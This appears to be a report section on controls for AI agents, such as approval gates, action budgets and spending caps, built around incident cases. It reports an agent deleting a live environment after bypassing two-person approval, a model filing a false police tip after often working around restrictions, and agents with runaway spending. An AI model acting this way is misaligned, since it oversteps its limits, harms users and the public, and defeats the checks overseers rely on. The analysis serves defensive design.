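The harm formula therefore depends on the time until the agent stops, which can be much longer than the time until someone notices the problem. Citigroup's trader similarly needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken share sale. A firm can measure the stopping time in advance by giving the agent a harmless task in a drill and timing how long staff take to halt it from wherever they normally work.

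### The engineer's authority

In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to live systems, but according to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that check. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

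An approval gate was the right kind of limit for this action, but this one did not distinguish the agent from the engineer. It might have worked if Kiro had had its own identity and been unable to skip the two approvals, whatever the engineer's access. A rate limit or an action budget would have made little difference, because deleting an environment may take only one command.

Recoverable deletion might have shortened the outage if restoring the old environment was faster than rebuilding it, but the available account does not give enough detail to tell. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards. The outage was at least the second such disruption within months, so the earlier one had not led to enough changes to prevent another.

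### The false police tip

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The case became public in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude's unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

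A cancellation window of ten seconds or even an hour would not have caught this error, because nobody noticed it for weeks. An action budget above zero would not have prevented it either, because the agent needed to submit only one form.

Anthropic afterwards set something close to a budget of zero by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents any outside submission during a test. This probably hinders testing little where researchers can build a realistic copy of a website, and more where the test depends on the real internet. A less drastic limit would let agents read live pages but require approval before they submit any form. Claude had often found ways around other restrictions, so the check would have to recognise a submission however the agent made it.

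### When agents overspend

*Token Budgets*, published in June 2026, is the best-documented collection of overruns, and the harm in it is mostly financial. Its 63 confirmed incidents come from complaints that developers posted on GitHub about 21 projects for building or running agents. It searched for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop" and selected projects partly because they had such problems, so, like the Carnegie Mellon study, it shows that the failure recurs but not how common it is.

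The sums were modest. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, and another user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days. Some agents wasted large numbers of tokens. In one case, a component that only monitored the agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single model call.

The catalogue sorts all 110 of its entries by cause, including feature requests and known gaps as well as the 63 incidents. The largest group, with 27 entries, involves agents that kept retrying something that did not work. In 22 entries, the software did not report costs properly. Others involve conversations that kept growing, so that each call cost more than the last, or agents that passed work to many sub-agents. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately.

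Existing caps failed to limit spending. Some frameworks had no spending cap, and in others developers capped the number of rounds instead. Because rounds vary greatly in price, these caps let spending reach as much as 14 times the intended limit in tests of a simulated retry loop. Tools that tracked spending usually checked it after each call, so they allowed one call too many before stopping.

Parallel agents can exceed a shared action budget even when each follows the rule. Suppose the budget allows 200 deletions and the agents have used 150. If two sub-agents check the counter at the same moment, each may see 50 left and delete 50 records, bringing the total to 250. In a test of this kind of race condition with a spending budget, an ordinary program overspent in all 30 runs. It never overspent when each agent had to lock the counter while using it.

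*Token Budgets* proposes reserving the highest likely cost before each call and refusing the call if the remaining budget cannot cover it. In 160 runs with two commercial models, this method never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call. The basic version set aside four to six times what the calls cost, which could tie up a lot of money on a prepaid account. It also cannot guarantee a cap for models that produce hidden reasoning, because providers charge for those tokens on top of the visible answer. An action budget for deletions avoids this problem when the harness can count the records before it deletes them.

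A strict cap can also stop legitimate work. An official multi-agent example from Pydantic AI, another toolkit for building agents, failed because it exceeded its own default token limit. A maintainer of OpenAI's toolkit admitted that the toolkit had no good way to wind down an agent that had run out of turns.

*Token Budgets* found no case in which a fix arrived before at least one user had paid for the fault. This is partly because its cases came from complaints, and people rarely complain about a bill that a cap kept small. Once someone reported a fault, developers often repaired it within a day or two, which is fast enough for a fault that costs $59 a day but would have been too slow for PocketOS.
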